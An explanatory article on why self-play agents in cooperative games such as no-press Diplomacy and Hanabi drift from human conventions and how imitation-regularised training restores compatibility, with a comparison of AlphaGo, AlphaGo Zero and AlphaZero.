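# How self-play game agents drift from human conventions, and how regularising them toward human play restores compatibility

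## Self-play, human conventions and the games Diplomacy and Hanabi

In self-play, a game-playing program improves by playing against, or alongside, copies of itself. The method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and two-player poker, in some cases without any human games to learn from. In these games, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In games that also reward cooperation, self-play has produced agents that do well with their own copies but badly with people, because the copies settle on habits that no person shares. One remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from a model that imitates human play. Most of the evidence on both the problem and the remedy comes from the board game Diplomacy (in a version without talking) and the card game Hanabi.

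### How the agents learn

The general framework is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what follows and collects rewards, and training adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. In a game, that total is the score, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge*.

A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position. In the agents discussed here, both are neural networks. In *search*, an agent compares where candidate moves lead before choosing one. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that looks one turn ahead. The policy network proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player, and the value network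 scores the positions that combinations of those actions would produce. An iterative procedure then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only their own.

Self-play ties these parts into a loop. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, both networks start with random parameters, copies of the current agent fill every seat, and search picks the moves. The policy network then learns to propose what the search preferred. The value network learns by a rule that, in its simplest form, reads:

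V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · (r + γ · V′)

Here s is a position, α the learning rate, r any reward just received and γ the discount on future value. V′ is the average value of the next positions if every player follows the equilibrium that the search found. Suppose the current estimate for a position is 0.20 and V′ is 0.30. With α at 0.1, no reward yet and no discounting, the estimate moves to 0.21. Over many millions of such updates the estimates become good, but only for games in which the agent plays every side, because no humans take part in the training.

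Behavioural cloning starts instead from records of human games. Supervised learning trains a policy, here called the *imitation policy*, to give high probability to the moves people made. The usual training loss for one human move is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to move a in game state s. The loss is about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5 and about 3.0 when it is 0.05. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) assembled 156,468 recorded Diplomacy games, 33,279 of them played without communication between players, and trained a network named DipNet on them.

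A policy cloned from human play picks up human habits, even ones nobody can explain. It also picks up blunders, and Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) observe that cloned models of chess, Go and Diplomacy players tend to play worse than the people they imitate.

### What a convention is

*Convention for One* (2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention as still arguably the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want to match their actions and have more than one good way to do it. An everyday example is two drivers meeting on a narrow road. In the table, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

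| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one to the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one did. The convention is arbitrary because this alternative exists. All of these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows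 they hold, knows that the others know, and so on.

Signals work the same way. Suppose a sender sees which of two states the world is in, and a receiver must act on that state but sees only the sender's signal, *a* or *b*. Either assignment of signals to states works, as long as both of them share it. *Convention for One* gives an example with only one person. Kate takes a pill in the small hours and cannot remember in the morning whether she did, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a message to her later self. Leaving the bottle upright could have carried the same message. The code works perfectly for Kate, but a house guest would not understand it. Agents that learn to signal only to their own copies are in much the same position.

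Neural networks fit Lewis's full definition of a convention badly, since it is far from clear that they have expectations about one another, let alone common knowledge. Philosophers have criticised the common-knowledge clause even for people. Bard and colleagues use the term freely for learned policies, but call it "merely a convenient abstraction to aid discussion". The working definition is therefore looser, and a convention is a shared way of acting that works because others act the same way, where another way would have worked as well.

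The phrase "as well" should be read loosely. Several philosophers since Lewis treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and habits in games support this view. Some of what strong human players do is arbitrary, some is good play, and some is probably a mistake that everyone makes. So when an agent's policy moves away from human play during training (*drift*), the agent may have abandoned a convention or found a better move.

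### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a game for seven players, each in charge of one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a power wins when it controls 18 supply centres. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls.

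On each turn of Diplomacy, every player secretly writes one order for each unit, and the players then reveal all orders at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet at sea) convoy an army across water. Every unit has a strength of one, and no province can contain two units. If two units try to enter the same province with equal strength, both stay where they started. An attacker needs greater strength than a defender to dislodge it, and the extra strength has to come from support.

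Suppose Germany has an unsupported army in Burgundy, France has an army in Paris, and Italy has one in Marseilles. Italy orders its army to move to Burgundy, and France orders its army to support that move. The attack has a strength of two against one, so the German army must retreat or disband. A player may support anyone's unit, and the unit's owner cannot refuse.

But the support order names a particular move by a particular unit, and it must match the move that unit's owner ordered. If Italy sent the army to Gascony instead, the French support does nothing, and Paris has used its turn. The orders must match exactly, even when one player writes both. In a webDiplomacy forum thread, *fleet support into the "wrong" coast*, a player quotes the current edition of the rules on a French fleet that sails to the north coast of Spain while a second French fleet, in Portugal, supports a move to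 the south coast. The move stands and the support is void. Even a correct support fails if another unit attacks the supporter from a neighbouring province, which Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* call cutting the support.

Diplomacy is difficult for a learning program. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average and a player may command up to 17 units, so a player often has more than 10^20 possible actions on one turn. A support order often has no visible effect unless it is combined precisely with other orders (Bakhtin et al., 2021). An agent could discover useful supports by chance only if its neighbours happened to give the right orders on the same turn.

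In ordinary Diplomacy players negotiate before writing their orders. The *no-press* version forbids messages, so the orders themselves have to do the talking. Paquette and colleagues list some of the ways players manage this. A support order can propose an alliance, and units placed on a border can declare a war. A player can suggest a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. No unit can enter Switzerland, so that order has no use on the board and works only because other players know what it stands for. (Some versions reject invalid orders, which closes this channel.)

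Researchers usually score a drawn game by *sum of squares*. If player i holds C_i centres at the end, the score is C_i² divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If a game ends with holdings of 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the squares add up to 238, so the leader gets 100/238, or 42.0%, the runner-up gets 26.9%, and the player with two centres gets 1.7%. If the leader had taken one more centre from the runner-up, the leader's score would have been 121/244, or 49.6%. The published rules split a draw equally among the survivors, which gives a leading player much less reason to press on. Under either system the seven scores add up to one, so the average is 1/7, about 14.3%.

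### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative game in which two to five players share one score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, so the maximum score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all of one teammate's cards of a single colour or rank ("your first and third cards are red") and uses one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The third mistake ends the game, with a score of 0 under the published rules. Much of the research before 2019 instead counted the cards successfully played before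 the third mistake, so a team that had played 20 would score 20 rather than 0. Comparing Hanabi results therefore requires checking which rule the researchers used.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell everyone the colour and rank of every card that matters. Players therefore read meaning into the choice of hint. Suppose your partner holds a playable red 1 and an unplayable yellow 1. Pointing out the 1s would not tell your partner which to play. If you point out the red card instead, your partner can infer from your choice that it is playable, and play it without knowing its rank.

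That inference depends on your partner reading hints the way you do. Bard and colleagues trained agents by self-play that used hints in different ways, each of which can work for a team that shares it. One agent used colour hints to mark the fourth card of its teammate's hand as safe to discard, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

### Measuring strength and human-likeness

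The *self-play score* is the score an agent gets when copies of it fill every seat. In Hanabi it measures how well a team can do when its members have agreed on everything beforehand, but not how well the agent would play with anyone else. In seven-player Diplomacy it does not measure strength at all, because the seven copies' scores always sum to one and so average 14.3% however well they play.

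*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs, or an agent with people. Bard and colleagues used the first kind, which they called ad-hoc team play, and showed the results as a grid, with each agent's score with itself on the diagonal and its scores with the others elsewhere. A large drop off the diagonal is good evidence that each run arrived at its own conventions. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence of compatibility. One of their training methods, Rainbow, produced nearly identical strategies across runs, which the researchers attributed to its very short memory and a similar starting point in every run. Such agents should play well with each other, but that is no reason to expect them to play well with people. The Hanabi scoring rule also matters more in cross-play, because unfamiliar partners misread each other's hints and lose lives that copies of the same agent would keep.

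Diplomacy researchers rely on the *1-versus-6 score*, the average score of one agent among six copies of another. A score above 14.3% means that the lone agent did better than an equal share. Because the result depends on which agent fills the other six seats, researchers who want to learn about play with people use a *human proxy*, a model trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used six copies of HedgeBot, which adds search to networks trained on human games. A proxy has weaknesses that people lack, and an agent can learn to exploit them. The score also doesn't separate tactical skill from understanding of other players' signals, so an agent with excellent tactics might score above 14.3% even if it reads its neighbours' signals poorly.

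*Top-1 accuracy* measures human-likeness directly, as the share of positions in games held out of training where a policy's most probable move is the one the human made. It cannot reach 100%, because people make different moves in the same position, and it depends heavily on what counts as a move. DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual unit orders when it was given the human's earlier orders for the same turn, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own earlier predictions. It predicted a player's complete set of orders only 23.5% of the time. Figures from different papers are hard to compare unless accuracy is calculated in the same way. The measure also weights every position equally, so a policy could match people on thousands of routine moves and get the rare order used to propose an alliance wrong, with almost no effect on its score.

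*Trials with people* measure compatibility with human players directly, but they are slow and noisy. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games of Diplomacy with 62 participants, 50 games for each of four agents. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a bot was playing but not which player it was. The standard error on the scores was still three or four percentage points, which made the better agents hard to rank. The participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and an online Diplomacy site, so they were enthusiasts. In Hanabi, Bard and colleagues noticed that people in online game rooms often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. They also note that human partners pick up cues from eye movements and from how long a teammate takes to decide.

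## Why maximising reward can move an agent away from human conventions

Self-play succeeds in chess, Go and two-player poker because of a theorem about games between two opponents. The theorem does not cover games with partners, so an agent can do as well as possible with copies of itself and still do badly with people.

### Nash equilibrium and the minimax guarantee

A *best response* is a policy that earns as much as possible against the other players' fixed policies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to all the others. Every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Nash proved this in 1951, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) go through the proof in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*.

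In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Kandasamy, in *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, works through a small case, in which the numbers are the row player's winnings:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5 | 1 |

If the row player always picks Top, the column player can pick Left and lose nothing. If the row player always picks Bottom, the column player can pick Right and lose 1. If the row player instead picks Top at random two times in three, it earns an average of 2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 5 = 5/3 against Left and 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3 against Right. It therefore averages about 1.67 whatever the column player does. The column player can hold the row player to exactly 5/3 on average by picking Left at random one time in six.

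Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every such game has a number like this 5/3, the *value* V:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may be random, and u is the row player's average winnings. The left side is the most the row player can guarantee, and the middle is the least the column player can hold them to. Kandasamy proves that the strategies that guarantee a player this value are exactly the equilibrium strategies, so all equilibria have the same value. The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* add a proof that equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium.

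In a balanced game, an agent that has learned any equilibrium will not lose on average to anyone, including people whose style it has never met, even if it has only played copies of itself. With enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, as Bakhtin and colleagues note in their 2022 paper.

The guarantee protects against losing but does not maximise winnings. Against a column player who always picks Left, for example, the equilibrium strategy earns 1.67, while Bottom would earn 5. Trained agents also only approximate an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) built an agent that beat top human players at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but a program they trained purely to exploit that agent won more than 85% of games against it.

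### What changes with partners

The guarantee can fail with three players, even in a zero-sum game. Facebook AI's announcement of the poker program Pluribus gives the Lemonade Stand game as an example. Players choose spots on a ring at the same time, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. If three players each work out an equilibrium separately, they may choose different ones and end up side by side.

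In Diplomacy, two players can gain together at the expense of a third, but they have to agree on the details because a support order must match the move exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that each way of dividing up an attack (which unit moves, which one supports, which region they target) may therefore be a stable equilibrium. An agent that has learned one of them will fail to coordinate with players who are used to another. More computing power doesn't help, since the agent has already found a good equilibrium. Language is the clearest case, because an agent that learned from scratch in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

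There is also no proof that the usual learning rules reach an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games and a few other classes. They often work anyway, as they did in six-player poker, but poker players have little need to cooperate.

### A game with two actions

The problem appears even in a game with two players and two actions. The players cannot talk, and both receive the amount in the table.

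| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick A** | 1 | 0 |
| **You pick B** | 0 | 1.2 |

Suppose you and a partner each pick A or B, and you both earn 1 if you match on A, 1.2 if you match on B, and 0 otherwise. If your partner picks A with probability p, then A earns you p on average and B earns you 1.2 · (1 − p), so A is the better choice when p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. It is an equilibrium for both players to always pick A, for both to always pick B, or for both to pick A with probability 1.2/2.2. The third equilibrium earns each player only about 0.545, and it is unstable because if either player's probability shifts even slightly, the other does better by always picking the option that has become more likely.

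If people pick A 90% of the time, an agent that always picks B earns 1.2 · 0.1 = 0.12 with them, and an agent that always picks A earns 0.9. In self-play, the B agent scores 1.2 and the A agent scores 1, so choosing by self-play score would select the worse partner for people. An agent can play safe by picking A with probability 0.545, which earns 0.545 on average with any partner, but an agent that knows what people do can earn 0.9.

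The equilibrium that self-play reaches depends on where the agent starts. Under one simple learning rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by the reward that action earned against a copy of itself, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. An agent that starts by picking A 90% of the time moves to 98.5% after one update and above 99.9% after two. An agent that starts at 50% moves to 45%, then 37%, 22%, 6% and finally below 1%. Agents that start above 54.5% end up at A, and those that start below it end up at B. Other rules that shift probability towards the action with the higher reward have the same dividing line.

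*Equilibrium selection* is the question of which equilibrium players end up at. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. In this game, the basin of B covers a little more than half of all possible starting points.

### Three routes away from human play

An agent that trains from scratch has no initial preference for human conventions. With random starting parameters, it chooses each convention about half the time, and training moves it to B. The training has worked as intended, because B is the equilibrium with the higher reward. If both conventions gave a reward of 1, the starting probability separating runs that end at A from runs that end at B would be 0.5, so small random differences in the starting parameters would determine which convention the agent learned. Separate training runs would then produce agents with different conventions, only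 some of them compatible with people.

Here, an agent that starts from an imitation policy avoids this problem. People pick A 90% of the time, which is well above the line, so self-play that begins from a copy of them stays at A. The agent also goes from picking B 10% of the time to never picking it, which raises its average score with people from 0.82 to 0.9. It has moved away from human play and become a better partner for people. Taken alone, the example suggests that starting from human play is enough to keep an agent compatible with people.

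That prediction depends on human play being close to an equilibrium. If it isn't, the agent can earn more reward by moving away from human play, and it may settle on a strategy that people can't work with. For example, in a game with three actions, both players again receive the amount shown, and people always pick X.

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y | Partner picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You pick X** | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
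| **You pick Y** | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| **You pick Z** | 0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The agent starts as a perfect imitation of people, so it trains against a copy that picks X. The best response to X is Y, which earns 1.1 and also improves the agent's score with people. Now the copy picks Y too, and the best response to Y is Z. No response to Z does better than Z, so training stops there. The agent's self-play score has risen from 1 to 1.2 to 1.4, while its score with people has gone from 1 to 1.1 to 0. Each change was a sensible response to the agent's partner at the time, but after the first change that partner no longer played like a person.

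Ties are a different matter. Suppose that an agent's copies do not react to some choice, so that A and B earn the same whatever anyone does, and people pick A 90% of the time out of habit. Reward then gives the agent no reason to leave 90% and no reason to return to it. Random variation in training can move the policy anywhere, and so can the small bonus for unpredictability that many training methods include. (Driving on the left or the right is not a tie in this sense. The two conventions pay the same, but a driver among left-hand drivers has an excellent reason to keep left.)

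When several actions earn the same reward, the agent's choice among them is harmless unless people attach meaning to it. In Diplomacy, for instance, a person can propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. An agent whose copies ignore this order loses no reward by forgetting what it means, but then it won't respond to a person's proposal.

Large games probably contain all of these situations, but nobody can count them or tell from the rules how far human play is from an equilibrium. Researchers therefore have to test in each game whether starting from human play is enough. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues found that it helped, but the agent still moved away from play compatible with people.

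### Adding a little data to self-play

An agent can also use data from the group it will join during training. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, considered an agent with a simulator of the game and a small sample of situations and the actions group members took in them. The sample is too small for behavioural cloning to produce a good policy. But they also assumed that the group plays some equilibrium, and a game typically has far fewer equilibria than policies. In principle, one could list the equilibria and choose the one that makes the sample most likely, but this is infeasible in a complex game, so they used the sample to influence which equilibrium self-play reaches.

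Lerer and Peysakhovich's theoretical result concerns *best-response dynamics*, in which two players take turns switching to a best response to each other's current policy. The starting policies are random, except that in every situation in the sample, the player takes the action recorded there. They proved that using the sample this way never shrinks the basin of attraction of the group's convention, and that it enlarges the basin if the sample includes the right situation. In the two-action game, the data only have to move the starting point past 0.545 for self-play to reach the group's convention.

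The proof requires that best-response dynamics always converge and that the game have *strategic complements*, which means that the more closely one player follows a convention, the more closely the other's best response follows it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) overstates the benefit when it claims that starting from an imitation policy can never hurt the chances of reaching the right convention. The theorem does not cover the game with X, Y and Z, because what people do there is not an equilibrium.

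Holding the agent to the sample of observed play throughout training, instead of only changing where training starts, can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five players who each choose A or B and earn one point for every other player who matches them. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. If one player must always choose A, the other four choosing B is also an equilibrium.

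With a neural network there is no simple way to set the policy in a few chosen situations and leave the rest alone. The practical method, *observationally augmented self-play*, therefore keeps an imitation term in the training objective. Each agent i maximises

(expected reward in self-play) + w · Σ log π_i(a | s)

where the sum runs over the sampled situations s and actions a for that agent, and w sets the weight of imitation. To rule out the spurious equilibria, w should shrink to zero during training. In the experiments Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it at 1, and the agents still ended up with compatible policies.

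"Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play" tests a method that combines self-play with imitation of a few recorded actions. In the first of its three games, ten agents drive around a grid, seeing only their own surroundings, and earn 1 for each goal they reach and −5 for each collision with another agent. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent trained under one did badly among nine trained under the other. With the combined method, 20 recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to teach a new agent which side the others drove on. Training an agent only to imitate those 20 actions did not produce a competent driver.

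The second game has a speaker, who knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener, who has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, so there are at least 20 · 19 · 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. Pairs that had trained separately could not communicate. Behavioural cloning was enough to train a new speaker, which only has to learn three symbols. For a new listener, which must also learn to navigate, cloning failed badly with fewer than about a thousand observations. The combined method did well with relatively few, because it uses the data to identify the convention and self-play to learn the skill.

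The third game is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid. An agent earns 1 for stepping on a plant. If both agents step on a stag together, each earns 5, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. Early in training neither agent hunts well, so going after the stag rarely earns anything, and both learn to gather plants. Ordinary self-play did not find joint hunting in any run, and Lerer and Peysakhovich had to alter the rewards to train partners that hunt. Given a moderate amount of data from these hunters, new agents often learned to hunt under the original rewards. They also scored higher with the hunters than two agents trained together by ordinary self-play scored with each other. So self-play can miss a convention, even one with higher rewards, if few starting policies lead to it.

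These experiments involved only trained agents, not people, so it was safe to assume that the existing groups played an equilibrium, and the players had no reason to betray each other. Neither is true in Diplomacy. If people play something like X in the three-action game, the imitation term has to counteract the reward throughout training. If its weight shrank to zero, as the theory recommends, nothing would keep the agent's play close to theirs.

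Following the existing convention isn't always best for an agent, either. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that agents trained to adapt to a range of partners end up deferring to poor conventions, because none of their training partners could switch to a better one. Their method adds partners that can follow several conventions but not all of them, so the agent has to find out which ones each partner can follow. If a partner in the two-action game starts with A and switches to B after one mismatch, an agent that insists on B earns 1 less than it would by playing A in the first round and 0.2 more in every later round, so it comes out ahead from the seventh round onwards. If the partner never switches, the agent earns nothing while it insists on B.

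## Go and chess: learning from human games and learning without them

Go and chess are games between two opponents, so the minimax guarantee applies and an agent has no partner to confuse. Between 2015 and 2018, DeepMind built programs for these games. The early ones learned from human games before training by self-play, and the later ones trained without them. Comparing the programs gives an idea of how much human data helps when only winning counts.

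### AlphaGo's four stages

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences, far too many to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a program that uses neural networks trained to pick out the moves worth considering and to judge positions without playing them to the end.

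The first stage was behavioural cloning. A 13-layer policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on the online KGS Go Server. On positions held out of training, its most probable move matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. A second, much cruder policy matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

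The second stage took a copy of the 13-layer network and improved it by self-play. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, which the researchers picked at random from a pool so that it wouldn't learn to beat only its latest self. The sole reward came at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then went back over the moves and changed the network's parameters ρ according to this rule:

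change in ρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the network's probability of playing move a in position s, and z is the final result for the player who made the move. Without z, this is the update for cloning, which treats every human move as a good example. With z, the update treats a move as a good example if the player went on to win and as a bad one if the player lost, regardless of whether people would play it.

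After a day and 1.28 million games, the new network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, while earlier networks trained only on human games had won 11%. Silver and colleagues described the second stage as steering the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games", and they measured it by games won. They didn't report how often the improved network still chose the human move, so how far it drifted from human play is unknown.

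The third stage trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When trained on complete human games, the network memorised them instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had their networks play 30 million games and trained on one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. To vary the positions, they had the imitation network play the opening moves, inserted one random move, and had the self-play network finish the game.

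The fourth stage, *Monte Carlo tree search*, put the networks together. The program explores possible continuations by running many simulated lines of play. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability a policy network gives the move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the simulations have rarely tried, and c, which sets its size, is the same for every move in the position. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40% and another 4%. At first the bonus is ten times as large for the first move, but after nine simulations have tried that move and none have tried the second, the two bonuses are equal. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate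 with the result of a quick game the crude policy plays to the end. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations chose most often.

### Searching with the weaker network

Either policy network could supply P. The self-play network was clearly the stronger player, but AlphaGo played better when the imitation network supplied P. Silver and colleagues wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

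The formula makes this explanation plausible. Suppose self-play has pushed a policy to 95% on one move and 1% on another that is actually better. If the two look equally good so far, the favourite needs 94 visits before its bonus drops to the level of the alternative's. With probabilities of 40% and 20%, one visit is enough. Search therefore has more trouble correcting a policy that barely suggests the right move than one that suggests too many moves. Still, the explanation was a guess, and the researchers reported no experiment that tested it.

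For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the self-play network's games worked better than one trained on the imitation network's games. The finished AlphaGo therefore used the imitation network, which had learned from human games, to suggest moves and the self-play value network to judge positions.

If the guess is right, the policy lost breadth, rather than a convention, during a day of self-play. It had learned that breadth from people, and losing it made the policy less useful for winning. The later method piKL also uses a human network in search, but to keep the agent's play close to people's.

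AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match and 3–2 in faster informal games. In March 2016 a larger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero starts from random parameters, and a single network produces both the move probabilities p and the value v. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, and these usually pick much stronger moves than p does. Training then moves p towards π, and v towards the game's actual result z, by minimising

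(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small term that discourages overfitting. The improved network guides the next round of searches, those searches produce a better π, and so on.

The second term is the cloning loss with a different teacher. If π is 1 for the move a human made and 0 for every other move, the term reduces to −log p for the human's move. This allowed the researchers to make an unusually direct comparison. They trained a network with the same architecture on KGS games, putting the human's move in place of the search's recommendation. (They also gave the first term much less weight, to avoid the memorisation that had troubled AlphaGo's value network.)

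The human-taught player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and ran a tournament with five seconds per move. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

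| Program | Start of training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | Random play | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent to compare with AlphaGo Zero because it had the same architecture, learning algorithm and tree search, but its training began with supervised learning on human games. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a match with two hours of thinking time per player.

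The match is strong evidence that a Go program can do without human data, but much weaker evidence that the human data held Master back. Master also kept the handcrafted input features and quick simulated games of the earlier versions, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the result suggested that reinforcement learning can far outperform systems that rely on human expertise. That is a fair reading for Go, but the researchers described the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position.

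### How often the self-taught network chose the human move

The comparison with the human-taught network also measured how human-like the networks were. The test positions came from professional games that neither kind of network had trained on. A "block" is a group of layers, so a 40-block network is about twice as deep as a 20-block one. The last column shows the average squared error in predicting who won, where giving both players even odds in every game would score 0.25.

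| Network | Professional's move ranked first | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a much weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

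By these figures, self-play overlaps with human play at least as much as it differs. A network that had never seen a human game ranked the professional's move first about half the time, out of some 250 legal moves. The imitation network, trained on amateur games, was 60.4% accurate on amateur moves and 54.3% accurate on professional ones. That 6.1-point drop is larger than the 5.3-point gap between it and the smaller AlphaGo Zero network on professional moves. The larger AlphaGo Zero network, which was also the stronger player, matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did, though size and training time both changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. But in many Go positions, such as a reply to a direct threat, any competent player makes the same move, so a network could match half of all professional moves and still play openings that looked quite foreign.

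AlphaGo Zero was also better than the human-taught network at predicting who won professional games. The paper's table of errors clearly shows this, although a sentence in its main text has the result reversed. Who is winning depends mostly on the position, and an agent can learn to judge this from anyone's games, including its own.

### Openings found and dropped

Human Go players know many *joseki*, standard sequences for contesting a corner of the board. Joseki resemble conventions in that both players know them and expect each other to follow them, but neither player needs the other to do so. A player who finds something better can play it and gain from the opponent's surprise.

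AlphaGo Zero discovered five common professional joseki during its three days of training, but the corner sequences it played most often kept changing. At 10 hours, its most frequent sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play that sequence too, but by the end of training AlphaGo Zero more often played new variants that nobody had known before.

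AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from human players. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a beginner. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random parameters. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

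During training, AlphaZero found the common human chess openings by itself and played them frequently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the work, lists twelve of these openings, each of which people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. In shogi, AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

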